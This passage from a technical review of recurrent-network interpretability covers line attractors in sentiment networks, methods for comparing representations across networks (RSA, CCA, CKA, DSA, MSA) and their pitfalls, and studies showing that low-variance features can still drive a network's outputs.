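which is the number of words after which a difference has shrunk to 37 per cent. At most of the fixed points, the slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 words, and the next two of around 100. The average Yelp review has about 175 words. Over that length, about 84 per cent of a difference survives along the slowest direction, but only 17 per cent along a direction with a time constant of 100.

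Linearisation also gives the lasting effect of a word. If x is the word's input vector and J_inp describes how the input changes the state, a word that occurred k steps ago contributes

Σ λ_a^k r_a (ℓ_aᵀ J_inp x)

to the current state. The sum runs over the eigenvalues. The left eigenvector ℓ_a determines how much of the word's effect enters each mode, and the right eigenvector r_a determines the direction in which that effect persists. For the slowest mode, positive and negative words gave values with opposite signs and neutral words gave values near zero. The direction r₁ ran along the line of fixed points.

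The two kinds of eigenvector matter for similarity maps, because they show which differences between states will last. Suppose that two units have the Jacobian

J = [1, 1; 0, 0.5]

with eigenvalues 1 and 0.5. A difference of (2, −1) between two states halves at every step and disappears. A difference of (0, 1) is less than half as long, but it turns into (1, 0.5), then (1.5, 0.25), and approaches (2, 0), where it stays. The left eigenvector for the eigenvalue of 1 is (1, 2). Its product with the first difference is 0 and with the second is 2, which is exactly what remains in each case. Euclidean distance would rank the two differences the wrong way round for anyone who wants to know what the network will remember.

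A line attractor that adds up positive and negative words ignores their order. The test accuracies (in per cent) suggest that this is nearly enough for the task. The bag-of-words model in the table sees which words a review contains but not their order:

| Data | Bag of words | Plain recurrent | Update-gate | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4 | 93.0 | 95.7 | 95.8 | 95.1 |
| IMDB | 88.5 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
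| Stanford | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.7 | 80.3 | 80.1 |

The gated networks had a clear advantage only on Yelp, where it was about two percentage points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that the networks also handle phrases such as "not bad" in some way that the line attractor does not explain. On IMDB, the bag-of-words model was better than every recurrent network.

They also compared the LSTM with its linearised version. Over a single step, the linear prediction was off by about 10 per cent. These errors accumulated over a review, and when the linearised version did the whole classification, it was much less accurate than the LSTM. A linear recurrent model that they trained from scratch was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM. Linear integration can therefore solve most of the task, but the LSTM may do more than that. The line attractor explains the network's main memory convincingly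 but its individual decisions less completely.

The mechanism appeared in almost all combinations of network and data set. One exception was the plain recurrent network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation.

### How exact a line attractor has to be

A perfect line attractor needs an eigenvalue of exactly 1 at every point along the line, and almost any change to the weights breaks this condition. With an eigenvalue of 0.999, a difference between two states along the line halves in 693 steps, and with 1.001 it doubles in about the same time. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a two-unit network that has a line of fixed points. Small changes to the network's weights leave either a single attractor or two attractors with a saddle between them.

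The network's behaviour may hardly change, even when the number of fixed points changes drastically. Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem from dynamical systems theory to show that, under certain conditions, a surface of the same shape survives close to the original one. The state still returns quickly to this surface and then drifts slowly along it. When they perturbed a six-unit network that had a ring of fixed points, between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points remained, but there was still a ring along which the state moved slowly.

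When a task ends before the drift matters, the slow surface is more informative than the exact number of fixed points on it. This is true of the sentiment networks, because a time constant of 1,000 words is long compared with a review, though it would be short compared with a novel.

### Language models that repeat a step before answering

Some recent language models update a hidden state repeatedly before producing each word. Geiping and colleagues (2025) plotted these states for one such model and found that some trajectories settled while others circled.

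Fixed-point analysis suits these models in one respect, because the text does not change while the model repeats its update. Holding the input constant is therefore more reasonable than it would be for a network that receives a new word at every step. A trajectory that settles suggests an attractor. A circling one is harder to interpret, because it could be a closed loop or a slow spiral into a fixed point. If the relevant eigenvalues have a magnitude of 0.99, a spiral shrinks to 53 per cent of its original size after 64 repetitions and could easily look like a loop. With a magnitude of 0.9, it would shrink to about 0.1 per cent.

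Random steps can also look like a smooth curve when plotted on their principal components, so a loop on such a plot needs checking in the full state space. If the state really circles, it should return close to its earlier positions in that space, and the distance it moves from one repetition to the next should not shrink towards zero.

Even a real loop or fixed point does not show whether the model is reasoning well, because an incorrect answer can be as stable as a correct one. In the COCONUT plots, the paths for correct and incorrect answers overlapped.

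### Changing inputs and missing points

The method's main limitation is that it describes a network only under constant input. That suits the three-bit network, which receives nothing between pulses, and the counting networks, which read runs of identical symbols. In the sentiment study, zero input is a reasonable stand-in for a neutral word, because the average word vector was almost zero and linearising around that average gave similar results.

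Elman's sentence networks are a harder case because they receive a word at every step, and each word has its own update. A fixed point for "boy" is the state that the network might reach after reading "boy" many times in a row, which never happens in his sentences. In ordinary sentences, the state may be far from any of these points when the next word arrives. Sussillo and Barak list inputs that change over time as a possible extension of their method.

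The 2021 study that cites the Hartman-Grobman theorem avoids relying on a single fixed point by training a second network alongside the recurrent one. For each hidden state, the second network supplies a nearby point around which to linearise, and training keeps these points close to true fixed points.

The search can also miss fixed points, because it starts from a limited number of states and may stop at a local minimum of q. If only one in a thousand starting states leads to a particular saddle, a search with 600 starts has a 55 per cent chance of missing it. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used 10,000 starting states, which would reduce that chance to less than 1 in 20,000. Repeating the search with new starting states is a simple check, and if it keeps finding new points, the list is incomplete. More starts won't help if they all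 come from a region of the state space that never leads to the missing point.

Finally, some networks operate away from fixed points, as Torre's did when noise drove them around a loop. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, built networks that follow a prescribed motion. Their examples include a 64-unit network that follows a repeating cycle and a 512-unit network that follows a chaotic attractor, on which the state never settles or repeats exactly. A list of fixed points would leave out most of what these networks do, so the analysis also has to include their trajectories.

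## Comparing the similarity spaces of different networks

A dendrogram, a plot of components or a list of fixed points describes only one trained network. Training the same design again from different random weights produces another network, which may solve the task differently. Neuroscientists have a further reason to compare solutions, because they train recurrent networks on the tasks they give to animals. If a network's activity resembles an animal's, the network might explain how the brain does the task.

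### Why hidden units have no counterparts

The hidden units of a network have no natural order. If we swap two units together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network gives the same outputs. In the toy network, a swap turns "boy" from (0.9, 0.2) into (0.2, 0.9) and "chase" from (0.1, 0.9) into (0.9, 0.1). If we then compared coordinates directly, the new "chase" would be 0.10 from the old "boy", while the two versions of "boy" would be 0.99 apart.

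A network with 128 units has about 4 × 10²¹⁵ such orderings. If the units use tanh, reversing the signs of a unit's bias and all its weights also leaves the outputs the same. Networks trained separately may have no correct ordering, because hidden states are distributed. One network might spread the subject's grammatical number over twenty units and another over fifty. The two networks might also differ in size.

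Distances between hidden states can be compared across networks even when their units don't correspond, because a dissimilarity matrix has one row for each input rather than each unit. Swapping units within a network leaves every entry the same, and networks of different sizes have matrices of the same size if they process the same inputs.

### Correlating two dissimilarity matrices

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares networks through these matrices. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced it to neuroscience in 2008, and Laakso and Cottrell had already compared artificial networks in much the same way. It takes three steps:

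1. Run the same n inputs through both networks and save the hidden states.
2. Compute the dissimilarity matrix of each network, D and D′.
3. Correlate the n(n − 1)/2 distances above the diagonal of D with the corresponding distances in D′.

Suppose that a second toy network has three hidden units and gives the (invented) states boy (0.1, 0.8, 0.5), girl (0.2, 0.8, 0.4), chase (0.7, 0.1, 0.5) and see (0.7, 0.3, 0.6). The distances are:

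| | boy–girl | boy–chase | boy–see | girl–chase | girl–see | chase–see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Second network | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.22 |

The correlation between the rows is 0.99. Both networks also rank the six pairs in the same order, so a rank correlation would be exactly 1.

The usual significance test for a correlation is too lenient for comparing two distance matrices, because it assumes that the entries in each matrix are independent. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 distances, but each input affects 99 of them, so a single unusual state changes 99 entries. Shuffling the order of the inputs in one matrix many times and recomputing the correlation each time gives a better estimate of the correlations expected by chance.

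### Canonical correlation and kernel alignment

Other methods compare the states themselves. Let X and Y be tables of the two networks' states, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and subtract from each column its mean. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the units in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max over a, b of corr(Xa, Yb)

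It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, which gives a list of correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. The similarity score is the average of these correlations.

CCA needs many more inputs than units. With only the four toy words, both CCA correlations between the two toy networks are 1, and they would still be 1 if we swapped "boy" and "chase" in one network. After centring, four states span at most three dimensions, so weighted sums of the second network's three units can reproduce any pattern over the four words.

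Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces this risk. It keeps only the principal components that explain most of each network's variance, typically about 95 per cent, and then applies CCA to them.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) keeps all the components but gives more weight to those with more variance. In its linear form it is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and for the two toy networks it is 0.99. CKA is closer to RSA than its formula suggests. Alex Williams, one of the two lead authors of the 2019 study of universality, points out in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that the two are formally equivalent once RSA includes a step that centres the data.

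These methods can disagree completely. Suppose that one network separates nouns from verbs by a distance of 1 and singular from plural by 0.01, that another network does the reverse, and that the two distinctions are independent. CCA gives two correlations of 1, because both networks contain both distinctions. SVCCA gives a correlation of 0, because it drops grammatical number from the first network and word class from the second, where each accounts for only 0.01 per cent of the variance. CKA gives 0.0002. CCA is the right method for comparing what a readout could in principle extract from each network, and CKA is the right one for comparing which words each network represents as most alike.

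### Comparing how the states move

None of these scores uses the update rule. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares the rules by which the states change:

1. Record the states of both networks over time, and place them in a space with more dimensions, usually by joining each state to several earlier ones.
2. For each network, find the matrix A that best predicts the next point in this space from the current one.
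3. Rotate or reflect one matrix to bring it as close as possible to the other, and measure what difference remains.

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the last step as

d(A_x, A_y) = min over C of ‖A_x − C A_y C⁻¹‖

where C can be any rotation or reflection. Suppose that one network preserves the activation of its first unit and halves that of its second at every step, and that another does the same with the units exchanged. Reflecting the space exchanges the units back, so their DSA distance is 0. A network that multiplies the second activation by 0.9 instead of 0.5 is 0.4 away from both. If a network followed the first rule but stored the second quantity at ten times the size, its DSA distance from the first network would still be 0, while RSA would register the change.

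The matrix A is only a linear approximation to a nonlinear network, and the distances depend on settings such as how many earlier states each point includes. A DSA distance is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. Huang and colleagues obtain one by comparing sets of trajectories from the same network.

What counts as "the same" differs from method to method:

| Method | What it compares | What it ignores |
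|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distances | distances between pairs of inputs | rotation, reflection, shifts and overall scale |
| CCA | weighted sums of units | any reversible linear change, including unequal stretching |
| SVCCA | weighted sums of the main components | unequal stretching of those components, and all the others |
| Linear CKA | the centred states, weighted by variance | rotation, reflection, shifts and overall scale |
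| DSA | linear rules for the next state | rotation and reflection of the rule |

### Thousands of networks on the same task

In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues asked which properties of a trained network depend on its design and which on its task. They used four architectures (the plain recurrent network, the update-gate network, the GRU and the LSTM), two activation functions (tanh and the rectified linear unit, or ReLU), three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. For each task, they trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starts, producing 2,880 networks.

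Two of the three tasks, storing three bits and producing a sine wave at a given frequency, came from Sussillo and Barak. The third was context-dependent integration, in which the network receives two noisy streams of numbers and a cue indicating which stream to add up.

They computed an SVCCA distance, 1 minus the average correlation, between every pair of network configurations and plotted the results with multidimensional scaling. In all three tasks, networks with the same architecture or activation function formed clusters. For the three-bit task, the differences were already visible in the distance matrix, so they were not an artifact of the scaling. CKA led to similar conclusions.

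"Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks" compares the fixed points in the three-bit task by turning each network into a graph. Each node is a fixed point, and the edges show how often the network moved from one fixed point to another when started 100 times near the first. These graphs hardly differed between architectures. In the sine-wave task, all architectures had one fixed point per frequency, with a mildly unstable rotation around it.

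The agreement was weaker for integration. All the networks had approximate line attractors, but the arrangement of the fixed points still clustered by activation function. The plain networks stored the running total in a single direction with an eigenvalue of 1, while the gated networks spread it over many directions with eigenvalues near 1.

Some of the contrast between geometry and fixed points comes from how each was measured. A graph records which fixed points lead to which but not the distances between them, so graphs have fewer ways to differ than geometries do. Comparing the graphs also required equal numbers of fixed points, so the team left out the networks with an unusual number, less than a tenth of the total. This makes the remaining networks look somewhat more alike than the whole population. Their graphs could still have differed in their connections, but they mostly did not.

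SVCCA can rate a trained network as more similar to an untrained network than to another trained one. In one example from the integration task, a trained tanh network correlated more strongly with both an untrained tanh network and an untrained ReLU network than with a trained ReLU network. Across many networks, the trained ReLU group was closer to the untrained ReLU group than to the trained tanh group. A likely reason is that random networks already arrange their states by recent inputs. ReLU units also can't go below zero, while tanh units can, and this shapes the states before and after training. A high SVCCA score between two networks is therefore weak evidence that they do the same thing, unless the score clearly exceeds that of an untrained control.

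### What makes solutions vary

Huang and colleagues measured how much networks' solutions to the same task vary and what affects that variation. They trained 3,400 plain tanh networks on four tasks: storing bits, producing sine waves, deciding which of two pulses separated by a delay was larger, and tracking a position from speed and direction. They stopped training each network once it reached a fixed error for its task, to compare networks that performed about equally well.

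For each condition they usually trained 50 networks with 128 units, and they measured variation at three levels. For the dynamics, they averaged the DSA distance over all pairs of networks, which is 1,225 pairs for 50 networks. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials (or of the delay) and took the standard deviation of the resulting errors. For the weights, they used

d(W₁, W₂) = min over P of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖

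where P runs over all the ways of reordering the units.

| Change | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | falls | rises | falls on longer trials |
| Stronger feature learning | falls | rises | mixed |
| Larger network | falls | falls | falls |
| Structural regularisation | falls | falls | falls |

They made the tasks harder by adding inputs and outputs. In the delay task, they also tried a longer delay and an additional output for the size of the difference. All of these changes made the networks' dynamics more alike. This supports Cao and Yamins's "contravariance principle" that a harder task leaves fewer workable solutions.

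Feature learning is how much training changes the hidden states. Networks with little of it are called lazy, and those with more are called rich. Kolen's claim that training mostly changes the readout describes a lazy network. Lazy networks keep the dynamics their random starting weights gave them, so it makes sense that their dynamics vary more.

The rise in weight variation is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues suggest that good solutions to hard tasks lie further apart in the space of weights. But doubling every weight in two networks doubles this distance, so some of the rise could come from larger weights. The formula also allows for reordering the units but not for reversing their signs, so two tanh networks that behave identically can be a positive distance apart.

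Harder tasks do not necessarily make similarity maps more alike. When Huang and colleagues measured variation with SVCCA, the four factors affected it differently from the dynamics. Two networks may therefore update their states in very similar ways but still place the same inputs at different relative distances.

### Solutions that ordinary training misses

The agreement on fixed points in the 2019 study could mean that the tasks require them, or only that ordinary training favours them. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, separated these explanations by training networks to be different. They trained a reference network in the usual way, then trained a second network on the same task with a penalty for resembling it:

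loss = task error + λ S(R₂, R₁)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the activations of the two networks, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and S measures how well a linear regression predicts R₁ from R₂. S is computed after removing the part of the activity that determines the output, because two networks that both do the task must share that part. A third network could then be penalized for resembling either of the first two.

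They avoided RSA and CKA for the penalty because a network can lower those scores without changing its solution. Suppose the reference network stores its answer along one direction, and a new network has an exact copy of that direction plus 99 unrelated ones with the same variance. The CKA between them would be only 1/√100, or 0.1. Linear regression would explain all of the variance when predicting the reference network from the new one, but only 1 per cent when predicting the new network from the reference. A prediction score is therefore incomplete unless one says which network predicts which.

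On context-dependent integration, all the ordinarily trained networks developed the familiar line attractors, regardless of random seed or initial weight scale. The penalised network solved the same task with oscillations. It had unstable fixed points but did not store the running total at them, at least not directly, and the shape of its trajectory distinguished the two contexts. Its DSA distance from the ordinary networks was much larger than the distances among those networks. Penalised networks also stored three bits without a stable fixed point for each memory.

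So these tasks do not require fixed-point attractors, and the universality reported in 2019 is partly a result of the usual training methods. The finding is still useful for networks trained in those ways, since even a wide range of starting weights did not produce the alternative solutions. Those alternatives sometimes performed better in difficult conditions or on inputs unlike the training data.

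*Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) suggests why training favours attractors. It analyses a linear network that has to reproduce the size of a pulse after a delay. If the aim is to keep the weights small, and the delay is not too short, the best solution holds the pulse along a single direction with almost no decay. Ordinary training from small starting weights arrives at nearly the same solution.

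If the aim is to keep activity low, the best solutions pass the signal through a chain of many directions and amplify it shortly before the output is needed. This amplification makes the networks more sensitive to noise. Most of their variance lies outside the directions that most influence the output, so a score that weights directions by variance, such as CKA, could fail to reflect much of the mechanism.

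### Distances along a surface

All the geometric methods above measure distances in straight lines through the state space. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, measure them along the surface that the states form. If a network rolls a flat sheet of states into a Swiss roll, points on adjacent turns of the roll become close in the state space, but their distance along the sheet stays the same.

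Their method, metric similarity analysis (MSA), starts from inputs that vary continuously, such as two angles. At each input it takes the Jacobian J of the hidden state, here for small changes in the input, and forms G = JᵀJ. This matrix gives the length of the change in state for any small change in the input. To compare two networks at that input, MSA solves Gv = λG′v for the values of λ and computes

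d = 1 − √(λ_min / λ_max)

It then averages d over the inputs. Suppose one network moves its state twice as far for a change in the first angle as for an equal change in the second, and another moves equally far for both. The values of λ are then 4 and 1, and d is 0.5. If one network doubles all the movements of the other, all the λ are equal and d is 0.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino trained recurrent networks and state-space models to remember two angles and reproduce them after a delay. They added time as a third coordinate so that the comparison covered dynamics as well as geometry. RSA separated the trained recurrent networks from the trained state-space models. But it gave trained and untrained state-space models the same similarity to a trained recurrent network, so it did not detect the effect of training. DSA was more sensitive to architecture, but it gave untrained recurrent networks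 the highest similarity to trained state-space models. Only MSA gave similarities that reflected both architecture and training.

MSA also showed that the recurrent network's geometry stayed largely the same during the delay, while the state-space model's geometry changed. This fits the design of the two models, because the state-space model's linear updates can't create the ring-shaped attractors that would hold an angle in place.

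This result is promising, but it comes from one task that suits the method well. MSA needs the network's function and a well-described, continuous set of inputs. Elman's words don't form such a set, because each is a separate vector with nothing between "boy" and "girl". RSA and CKA need only a list of states and work even with a sparse sample of inputs.

### High scores from different mechanisms

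A similarity score also depends on the inputs the researcher chooses. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, showed that two systems can respond to entirely different features of their inputs and still have almost the same dissimilarity matrix. They call this the mimic effect. It arises when inputs that are close on one feature are also close on the other.

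The toy words also show how an RSA score can change with the test inputs, which Dujmović and colleagues call the modulation effect. Suppose every test sentence is a noun followed by a verb. A network that only counts words, with one state for the first word and another for the second, gives distances of 0 within each word class and 1 between the classes. Its RSA score with the first toy network is 0.96, although it does not distinguish nouns from verbs. Sentences such as "boy chase girl" would expose the difference, because the counting network would separate "girl" from "boy".

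Their main experiments used networks that classify images. They trained one copy of VGG-16 on ordinary photographs in ten categories. They trained another copy on photographs with a single added pixel whose position revealed the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them matched the distances between the categories in the first network. The second network learned to rely entirely on the pixel, and its accuracy fell from perfect to near chance when the pixel was removed.

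On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two ordinary networks. When the positions did not match the first network's distances, the score was much lower, even though those networks relied on a pixel in the same way. On images without the pixel, all the scores were low.

They repeated the experiment with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. A network that relied on a small patch in each image matched the monkeys' dissimilarity matrix as well as a network trained on natural images did. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a later workshop paper, explains that this matters because researchers often describe networks with high RSA scores as good models of biological vision, although these networks fail to account for most vision experiments in psychology.

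Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels deliberately to produce a match, so these experiments show only that a misleading score is possible. Their argument that it is also likely rests on the hierarchy of natural categories. Dogs and cats resemble each other more than either resembles a ship in shape, in colour and in texture. A network that uses only texture could therefore have distances similar to those of one that uses only shape. Language has the same kind of overlap, because words of one class tend to share their positions, their neighbours and their likely successors. (A feature that is easy to compute can also dominate such a score.)

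The developers of RSA make a weaker claim for the method than the one its critics attack. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a paper on testing RSA results published before the criticism, treats the distance matrix as a summary of the information in a population of neurons. A linear readout extracts one projection of the states, while the full matrix, with suitable allowance for noise, captures what any linear readout could extract. On this view, a high score means that two systems make similar distinctions available among the tested inputs, not that they compute those distinctions from the same features. Dujmović and colleagues accept that many researchers are careful about this but object that readers go on to infer a shared mechanism.

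The developers also provide statistical tests for whether a result would generalise to new inputs, which partly addresses the modulation effect. Resampling the inputs shows how much the score depends on which ones were tested. It can't reveal a confound that all the inputs share, such as the telltale pixel in every photograph, because every resampled set contains it too.

Finding such a confound requires inputs on which the possible mechanisms would give different distances. For the Reber strings, these include pairs such as TSSXXV and TSSSXXV, which would produce the same hidden state in a network that retains only the last five letters. Such pairs are rare among all possible pairs of strings and would barely change an overall correlation, so they need a separate score.

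## Whether the network uses the structure that the picture shows

A map can show the distances between hidden states accurately and still leave out what determines the output. Suppose a network has two hidden units and four equally common states, (3, 0.3), (3, −0.3), (−3, 0.3) and (−3, −0.3), and its output is the sign of the second activation. The variances along the two axes are 9 and 0.09, so the first axis accounts for 99 per cent of the total. Every state's nearest neighbour gives the opposite output. Grouping the states by the first activation gives a silhouette score of 0.90, while grouping them by output gives −0.45.

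If we set the second activation to its average of 0, we remove only 1 per cent of the variance, but accuracy drops from 100 to 50 per cent because the output no longer depends on the state. If we remove the first axis instead, we remove 99 per cent of the variance, but accuracy stays at 100 per cent.

A smooth readout can still turn a small difference between hidden states into a large difference in the output. For example, a weight of 10 on the second unit turns a difference of 0.6 in that unit into a difference of 6 in the output. Low-variance directions in real networks can also hold interesting structure, since Elman found his pattern of embedded clauses along the eleventh principal component. Variance alone does not show whether a network uses such a direction.

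### Weighting activations by their connections

In 1989 Sanger proposed multiplying each activation by the weight of the connection that carries it to the output. A large activation has little effect through a tiny weight, and a large weight has little effect if the activation is tiny. Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, define the contribution of unit j to output k for input i in a form equivalent to

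c_ijk = w_jk a_ij s_ki

where w_jk is the weight, a_ij is the activation and s_ki is the sign of the correct output. A positive contribution pushes the output towards the correct answer and a negative one pushes it away. Contributions also solve the scaling problem of rectified linear units, because rescaling a unit without changing the network's behaviour leaves all its contributions the same.

Sanger applied principal component analysis to the contributions in a small version of NETtalk to see how the task was distributed across the hidden units. Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks that add hidden units during training and also connect the inputs directly to the outputs. A map of the hidden units alone would not show the effect of these direct connections. In one experiment, three networks learned to compare the sum or product of two numbers with a third number. The networks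 added different numbers of hidden units, but in each network, three components of the contributions separated the possible answers and distinguished addition from multiplication.

The sign in the formula can hide a unit that the network uses. In the four-state example, with readout weights of 0 and 10, the second unit's contribution is 3 for every state. Because this contribution has no variance, principal component analysis would miss the only unit that matters. Without the sign, the contribution is 3 or −3 and accounts for all the variance. Shultz and Elman found a similar problem in networks that had to distinguish two interlocking spirals, and they suggested that contributions without the sign might be more useful.

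In a recurrent network, a unit's contribution to the output doesn't fully measure its role, because the unit can influence later states without affecting the current output. In Elman's stream of bits, for example, the first bit of each group is useful only for predicting the third, so its contribution to the output can be zero when storing it matters most.

### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) directly tested the link between variance and use in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a four-layer feedforward network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. One output had to match a single input, which is easy. Another had to indicate whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1, which is hard because changing any one of the four reverses the answer. The remaining inputs were noise. The network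 learned to get both answers right on every new list.

Both outputs read from the same last hidden layer, so the two features had the same role there. To measure how strongly the layer represented a feature, Lampinen and his co-authors predicted each hidden state from the feature alone and computed

R² = 1 − Σ ‖h_i − ĥ_i‖² / Σ ‖h_i − h̄‖²

where ĥ_i is the predicted state and h̄ is the average state. For a feature with two values, the prediction is simply the average state for each value. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, give the result as over 50 per cent for the easy feature and only around 5 per cent for the hard one. Most individual units responded to the easy feature, and even the units that carried information about the hard one usually varied more with the easy one.

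The network relied on the hard feature despite its small variance. For each feature, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average hidden states with and without it, then added multiples of that difference to the hidden states. Moving the states along the easy feature's direction reversed every easy answer and no hard ones. Moving them along the hard feature's direction reversed the hard answers without affecting the easy ones, except when the push was extremely large. Reversing the hard answers took a smaller push, as expected from the feature's small variance.

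### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

One cause of the gap is the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and even before training, a linear classifier could read that feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98 per cent accuracy. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, particularly while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. When Lampinen and his co-authors trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close.

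The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. A simpler case is XOR, the rule behind Elman's stream of bits, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is 1. Two hidden units can compute it in either of these ways:

| X, Y | Units for "X or Y" and "X and Y" | Units for "only X" and "only Y" | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
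| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

One network's readout computes XOR by subtracting "X and Y" from "X or Y", and another's does so by adding "only X" to "only Y". XOR explains just a third of the variance in each network's hidden states, although neither network computes anything else. The rest comes from differences between inputs with the same answer.

To allow for this, Lampinen and his co-authors predicted the hidden states from the full pattern of inputs behind the hard feature, which covers every way of encoding it. When both features were trained together, the easy feature still explained much more of the hidden states than the hard one. When the hard feature was trained first, the gap vanished, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more. Learning order and multiple encodings together seem to explain most of the difference. However, using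 the full pattern can overstate how much the hard feature explains, because it also counts any trace of the four inputs that the network doesn't use.

Features present in 10 per cent of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. Lampinen and his co-authors point out that the network gets fewer opportunities to learn from a rare feature. But some of the effect is arithmetic, because if both features move the state by the same distance, the rare one's variance is proportional to 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, and the common one's to 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

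The bias toward easy features has exceptions. When the researchers combined the optimiser Adam with dropout, which silences random units during training, the hard feature ended up slightly ahead of the easy one at moderate dropout rates.

### What the analyses inherit

Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, so it favours the easy feature. On a plot of the first two components, the states formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature was not visible. When the researchers kept only these two components, the network still got every easy answer right but did no better than chance on the hard ones. It needed at least four components to do better. Training the network on more easy features moved the hard feature to even lower-ranked components. t-SNE showed the hard feature somewhat better when there was one easy feature, but not when there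 were many.

Representational similarity analysis, which correlates the distances in two networks, has the same bias. Networks trained on two hard features could look less similar to each other than to networks trained on two easy ones. Cosine and Euclidean distance gave qualitatively similar results.

The two XOR networks show how this happens. The network with the "or" and "and" units gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same state and puts (0, 0) and (1, 1) farthest apart. The network with the "only" units does the opposite. The two sets of distances have a correlation of −0.79, although the networks give the same answer to every input.

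A feature's share of the variance can still affect how other systems use the hidden states. Lampinen and his co-authors trained new classifiers on the hidden states to predict a label that the easy and hard features indicated equally well, and the classifiers relied mostly on the easy feature. The dominant feature on a map may therefore be the one that another system would learn to use first, even if the original network relies on both equally.

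### Computing with encrypted states

In principle, the format of a hidden state may reveal nothing about how a system uses it. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted result that, when decrypted, matches the result of the same step in the ordinary calculation. The computation depends on the information in the encrypted data, but the encryption is designed to stop anyone from reading it.

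A much simpler scheme has a similar property. It stores a bit b by choosing a random bit r and setting two units to r and b + r, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. A 0 becomes (0, 0) or (1, 1), and a 1 becomes (0, 1) or (1, 0). The average state is the same for both values of b, so b explains none of the variance. Two different codes for the same bit are farther apart (1.41) than codes for different bits (1). Yet adding two stored pairs unit by unit gives a valid code for the sum of their bits.

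Networks are unlikely to learn anything this opaque by accident. Computing with homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and his co-authors suggest that such constraints may push learning systems towards simpler formats. Still, the example shows that failing to find a feature on a map doesn't prove the network lacks it.

### How far this applies to networks that read sequences

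The 2024 experiments used feedforward networks, image networks and transformers, so applying the results to recurrent networks is an extrapolation. The argument about XOR doesn't depend on the architecture, since a recurrent network can also encode a nonlinear feature in several ways. But the size of the bias, and even its direction, may differ in recurrent networks.

The transformers had an encoder, which read the sequence, and a decoder, which output the answers one at a time. When the answers were several features of a string of letters, the features output earlier generally explained more of the variance in the decoder. In other transformers, which read strings of nested brackets, the maximum depth of nesting explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, but the type of the first bracket, a simpler feature, explained the most just before the output. Whether the model seems sensitive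 to structure could therefore depend on which layer is analyzed.

In transformers trained on English-like sentences, the identity of a noun explained far more variance in the hidden states near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural. Lampinen and his co-authors attribute this to grammatical number having only two possible values, while a noun can be any of several words. A map of such states would tend to show which noun the model was processing rather than its number, even if the model output both.

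### Decoding a hypothesis

If a map can miss a feature that the network uses, one alternative is to look for a specific feature directly. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) did this in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, using GRUs with 15 hidden units that read arithmetic expressions such as "(5 − ((2 − 3) + 7))" one symbol at a time. The networks had to give the value of each expression, and most of them generalised well to expressions longer than those in training.

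Hupkes and her co-authors considered two ways of doing the calculation. A recursive strategy works out each bracket separately and stores the unfinished results. After the 3 in the example, its current result is 2 − 3, or −1. A cumulative strategy keeps a running total and changes the sign of each number according to the brackets around it. At the same point, its total is 5 − 2 + 3, or 6.

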